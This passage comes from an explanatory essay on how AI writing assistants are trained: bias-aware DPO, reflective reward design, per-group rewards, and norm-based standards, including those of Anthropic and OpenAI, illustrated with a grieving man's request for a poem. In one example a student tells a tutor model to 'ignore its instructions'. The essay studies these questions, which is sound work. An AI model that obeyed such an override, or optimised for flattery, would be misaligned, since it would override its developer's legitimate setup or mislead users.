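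The effect was smaller with real people. With ratings from 227 annotators who tended to favour longer answers, ordinary DPO lengthened the small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase, which may or may not be the right amount, since a longer answer is sometimes better. The method also removes only the leanings that developers think to declare.

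The votes don't show how much of a shared leaning is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes show how raters' leanings differ, provided enough raters judged the same pairs. But the votes would be the same whether all raters had a bias towards rhyme or rhyme made poems better. Moving an amount $c$ from the shared bias into the reward changes no predicted vote, yet it multiplies the trained model's odds of using rhyme by $e^{c/\beta}$. With $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise about 148-fold.

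By default, the method keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model, which assumes that the starting model's rate was right. Developers can set a different rate. Ferrara and colleagues call choosing the rate and choosing which features to treat as bias "a normative decision", and say that the people affected should take part in it.

Replacing general readers with trained ones doesn't avoid that decision. The best argument for trained readers is that they notice faults other people miss and agree with each other more, so a reward model can learn more from each vote. But their dislike of the stars may be good judgment, a habit from writing school, or both. The main problem with using their judgment as a target is that they aren't judging what Tomasz needs, which is a poem that will mean something to his family. A writing graduate may be no better at predicting that than his aunt.

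### Asking people to think first

Reflective preference has the strongest claim to represent what is good for the user, but the data are the hardest to get, because the model has to write the poem before anyone can find out how Tomasz feels about it a year later.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to get some of the reflection done before the rating. Their system works as follows:

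1. A person sees a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour and explains whether each one is, say, respectful.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider.
3. The person responds to these suggestions and can go back and revise the earlier explanations.
4. The system asks about the example it is least sure of.
5. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new examples as that person would.

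In their first study, 21 people judged an agent that picked apples on a grid shared with other agents. An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), gives an example of the dialogue, in which the system might guess that someone cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then suggest considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

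The resulting judge predicted each person's judgments of new scenes with a balanced accuracy of 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective dialogue and 50 percent for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, and the accuracies were 65 percent with the dialogue and 53 percent without it. With so few participants, the plausible gain from the dialogue in the second study ranges from 4 to 27 points.

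These results show that talking to people helps a model predict their judgments, but they don't clearly show that people formed better preferences. The reflective version also included more text, because it contained each person's replies to the suggestions. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study and 1 of the 9 in the second revised their explanations. Participants judged the test scenes just after the dialogue, so it's unknown whether they would have stood by those judgments a month later. In interviews, several said that the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. This change could have come from reflection or from the language model influencing the preferences it was supposed to learn.

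Neither study involved writing, but the method would be easy to try with poems. The system could tell Tomasz that he seems to choose poems that rhyme, and suggest that he also consider whether a poem could be about anybody and whether everything in it happened. He might still choose the rhymed draft, but a developer would learn more from that choice than from his history of birthday verses.

The dialogues took about 16 minutes on average in the first study. If developers spent that long on a comparison for each of the 33,000 or so prompts in InstructGPT's comparison data, the work would take about 8,800 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost about $264,000. A large AI company could easily afford that. Delay is the more serious obstacle, because ratings from a year later would describe a model that the company may already have replaced.

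### A reward for each person or group

Separate rewards solve the neutral-style problem because each reader can get their own region's style. They need much more data from each person, so they make sense only if people differ enough to justify collecting it.

In the studies by Blair and colleagues, people agreed only modestly about respect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. Small neural networks, each trained on 30 of one person's labels, averaged 59 percent accuracy, while a single network trained on everybody's labels scored 48 percent, no better than guessing. People agreed more about the driving dilemmas, with a kappa of 0.46, and pooling those labels lowered one type of network's accuracy by 2 points and raised another's by 10. General readers of AI prose agreed even less, but that favours personal rewards only if their choices reflect stable tastes rather than noise.

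Grouping raters with similar tastes reduces the data needed from each one. EM-DPO, a 2026 method by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues, estimates which group each rater belongs to, trains one model per group, uses those models to improve the estimates, and repeats the process. A further step, MinMax-DPO, combines the models so that the worst-served group loses as little as possible.

Ferrara and colleagues' own implementation of the method didn't find the groups among their simulated raters. The 60 raters were split evenly into three types, but the method put 54 to 58 of them into one type. It also took five times as many training steps as any other method in the comparison. This may have been an unfavourable test, because two of the three types leaned the same way on both features. The data also contained only pairs, whereas the title of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper refers to "the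 necessity of ternary preferences", meaning choices among three responses.

Even with the right groups, a fair compromise can bring back the neutral style. One way to protect minorities is to train a single model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward of group $g$. Suppose readers get 1 point from their own region's style, 0.6 from the neutral style and nothing from the other nine regional styles. A model that rotates through the regional styles gives every group 0.1 on average, while one that always writes neutrally gives every group 0.6, so the fair model writes neutrally. Every group can get 1 only if the model's input includes the reader's region, either from the start or in reply to a question.

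The main problem with personal rewards is that they can tie people to their past choices. A reward based on Tomasz's birthday verses scores a funeral poem as if it were for a birthday, and one based on the choices of someone who enjoys flattery will favour more flattery. Ferrara and colleagues also recommend treating estimates of individual raters' biases as personal data, and a detailed model of someone's taste surely deserves at least as much protection.

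### Standards for an assistant

Tan and colleagues think the trouble with all these proposals is that they treat some set of preferences as the thing to aim at. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and under the influence of other people and their circumstances.
2. As a result, a person's preferences can be incomplete, and can conflict between contexts or change over time.
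3. When that happens, the preferences themselves can't determine which of them an AI system should serve.
4. Something else has to, and for a system with a particular job, the standards of that job are the natural choice.

Someone who favours reflective preference will object to step 3, because more information can settle many conflicts. Tan and colleagues accept this where people are simply learning what they want. But people can also change without becoming better informed, for instance by adapting to an oppressive situation or taking up a new way of life. Tan and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows how to determine in practice what a person would endorse on reflection.

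Tan and colleagues argue that RLHF already works with norms to some extent. Raters usually judge responses against a standard, such as which one follows the instructions better, rather than say which one they would like to own. On this view, a rating is evidence about whether an output meets the standard. Tan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks, where people can weigh the relevant considerations against each other, but they think a general assistant needs a broader objective. Their ideal assistant treats what someone wants as uncertain, helps people make hard choices without pretending one option is best, respects the values behind a request, and doesn't harm others.

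Norms also depend on someone's judgment. Two conscientious assistants could disagree about whether to give a grieving man a poem full of clichés, and a developer would have to decide which of them is the ideal. Tan and colleagues propose that the people with a stake negotiate the standards. For example, if most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, it would win a majority vote, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. That is better than a vote by people who bear none of the harm. But the result then depends on who takes part and how much bargaining power they have, and novelists might reasonably worry about both.

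Still, published norms partly address Hua and Raley's worry that writers can't contest a reward model, because a writer can read a rule about imitating living authors and object to it.

The main failure of norms is that they leave a lot undecided. A rule against inventing facts about the user excludes the lake draft, but it doesn't settle whether the poem should rhyme. In the invented scores, the plain draft's lead of 0.6 over the rhymed one reflects a further judgment that a good assistant uses what the person said. For poems, the choice among the drafts that norms allow still depends on somebody's preference.

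### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two of the largest AI companies publish standards of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's standards for how its Claude models should behave, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to consider five things about a person's request: what they want right now, their deeper goal, standards they haven't mentioned, their right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. Askell and colleagues warn that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and say people should return to Claude only as they would to a friend who is good for them.

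Their rule about dependence also uses reflective preference, allowing Claude to let people rely on it in ways "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get different help. By the same reasoning, Claude could write Tomasz's poem for him, but should probably do more coaching with someone trying to become a poet.

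OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) compares the assistant to a conscientious employee. The assistant may politely push back on a request that goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. It should keep the user's long-term goals in mind without pursuing goals that the instructions don't state or imply. It should also assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for things like kindness, truth and self-actualization. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent in the product that doesn't benefit them.

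Both companies reject short-term approval as the final goal, and both warn against paternalism. They differ over how much the model should care. Anthropic wants Claude's help to come from concern for people's overall flourishing. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want models to pursue it on their own initiative. It argues that training models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would mean settling moral questions for everyone. That is a fair worry about power, but OpenAI can't entirely avoid making moral choices for users, because assuming that they weakly prefer truth and kindness is also a moral choice, though a mild one.

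For Tomasz, the two approaches would probably lead to much the same reply. OpenAI lets context override its defaults about style, so a mention of hymns might be enough to get rhymes. Only an explicit instruction can override its default of truthfulness. The lake draft falls between these cases, because a poem can be fiction but Tomasz would be reading this one to people who knew her. Under either document, a sensible reply would tell him that the memory is invented and let him decide whether to keep it.

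These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and that the document doesn't fully describe their training. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Neither company's standards come from the kind of negotiation that Tan and colleagues have in mind. OpenAI invites public feedback, but its own staff approve the final text. Anthropic consulted outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among the contributors, so the norms partly reflect the judgment of a model they are meant to guide.

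### When the request should decide

Models could do whatever people ask instead of optimizing a chosen target, and in matters of taste they mostly should. If Tomasz asks for rhymes in a funeral poem, trained readers' opinions of rhyme are no reason to refuse him. His request is also better evidence than a reward model's score, because it concerns this particular poem and funeral.

But his actual request fits all three drafts. Most requests leave most choices open, so the model needs a default for them. The default matters most for people who don't know what to ask for, and they are also the easiest for a developer to steer without their noticing.

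People can also ask for something, or accept it, because they have overlooked a fact. Tomasz may love the lake draft without having thought about what his aunt will say. Telling him that the model made up the memory isn't paternalistic, because he can still use the draft, but refusing to write it once he understands this would be paternalistic. Similarly, a model that gives an honest opinion of someone's poem instead of flattering them, then helps with whatever they decide, isn't being paternalistic.

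Sometimes another person has a legitimate say. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints, and a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model keeps giving hints. This refusal is easy to defend if the user is an adult who signed up for the tutor, because they in effect asked for it in advance. If a school chose the tutor for the student, the justification has to be that adults may sometimes decide what helps a child learn. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) applies similar reasoning to users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from adults'.

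Cost pushes developers towards blind comparisons and norms that an AI judge can check, which are also the targets that depend least on knowing the particular user. A model can easily learn more about the user by asking. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, while OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions, and someone arranging a funeral has little patience for a long list of them. But the model could ask Tomasz whether he wants rhymes and whether he remembers a particular day with his grandmother. With his answers, it could write a rhymed poem about the bees and a real afternoon. That poem might do well under all six targets, which conflicted partly because there were only three drafts to choose from.
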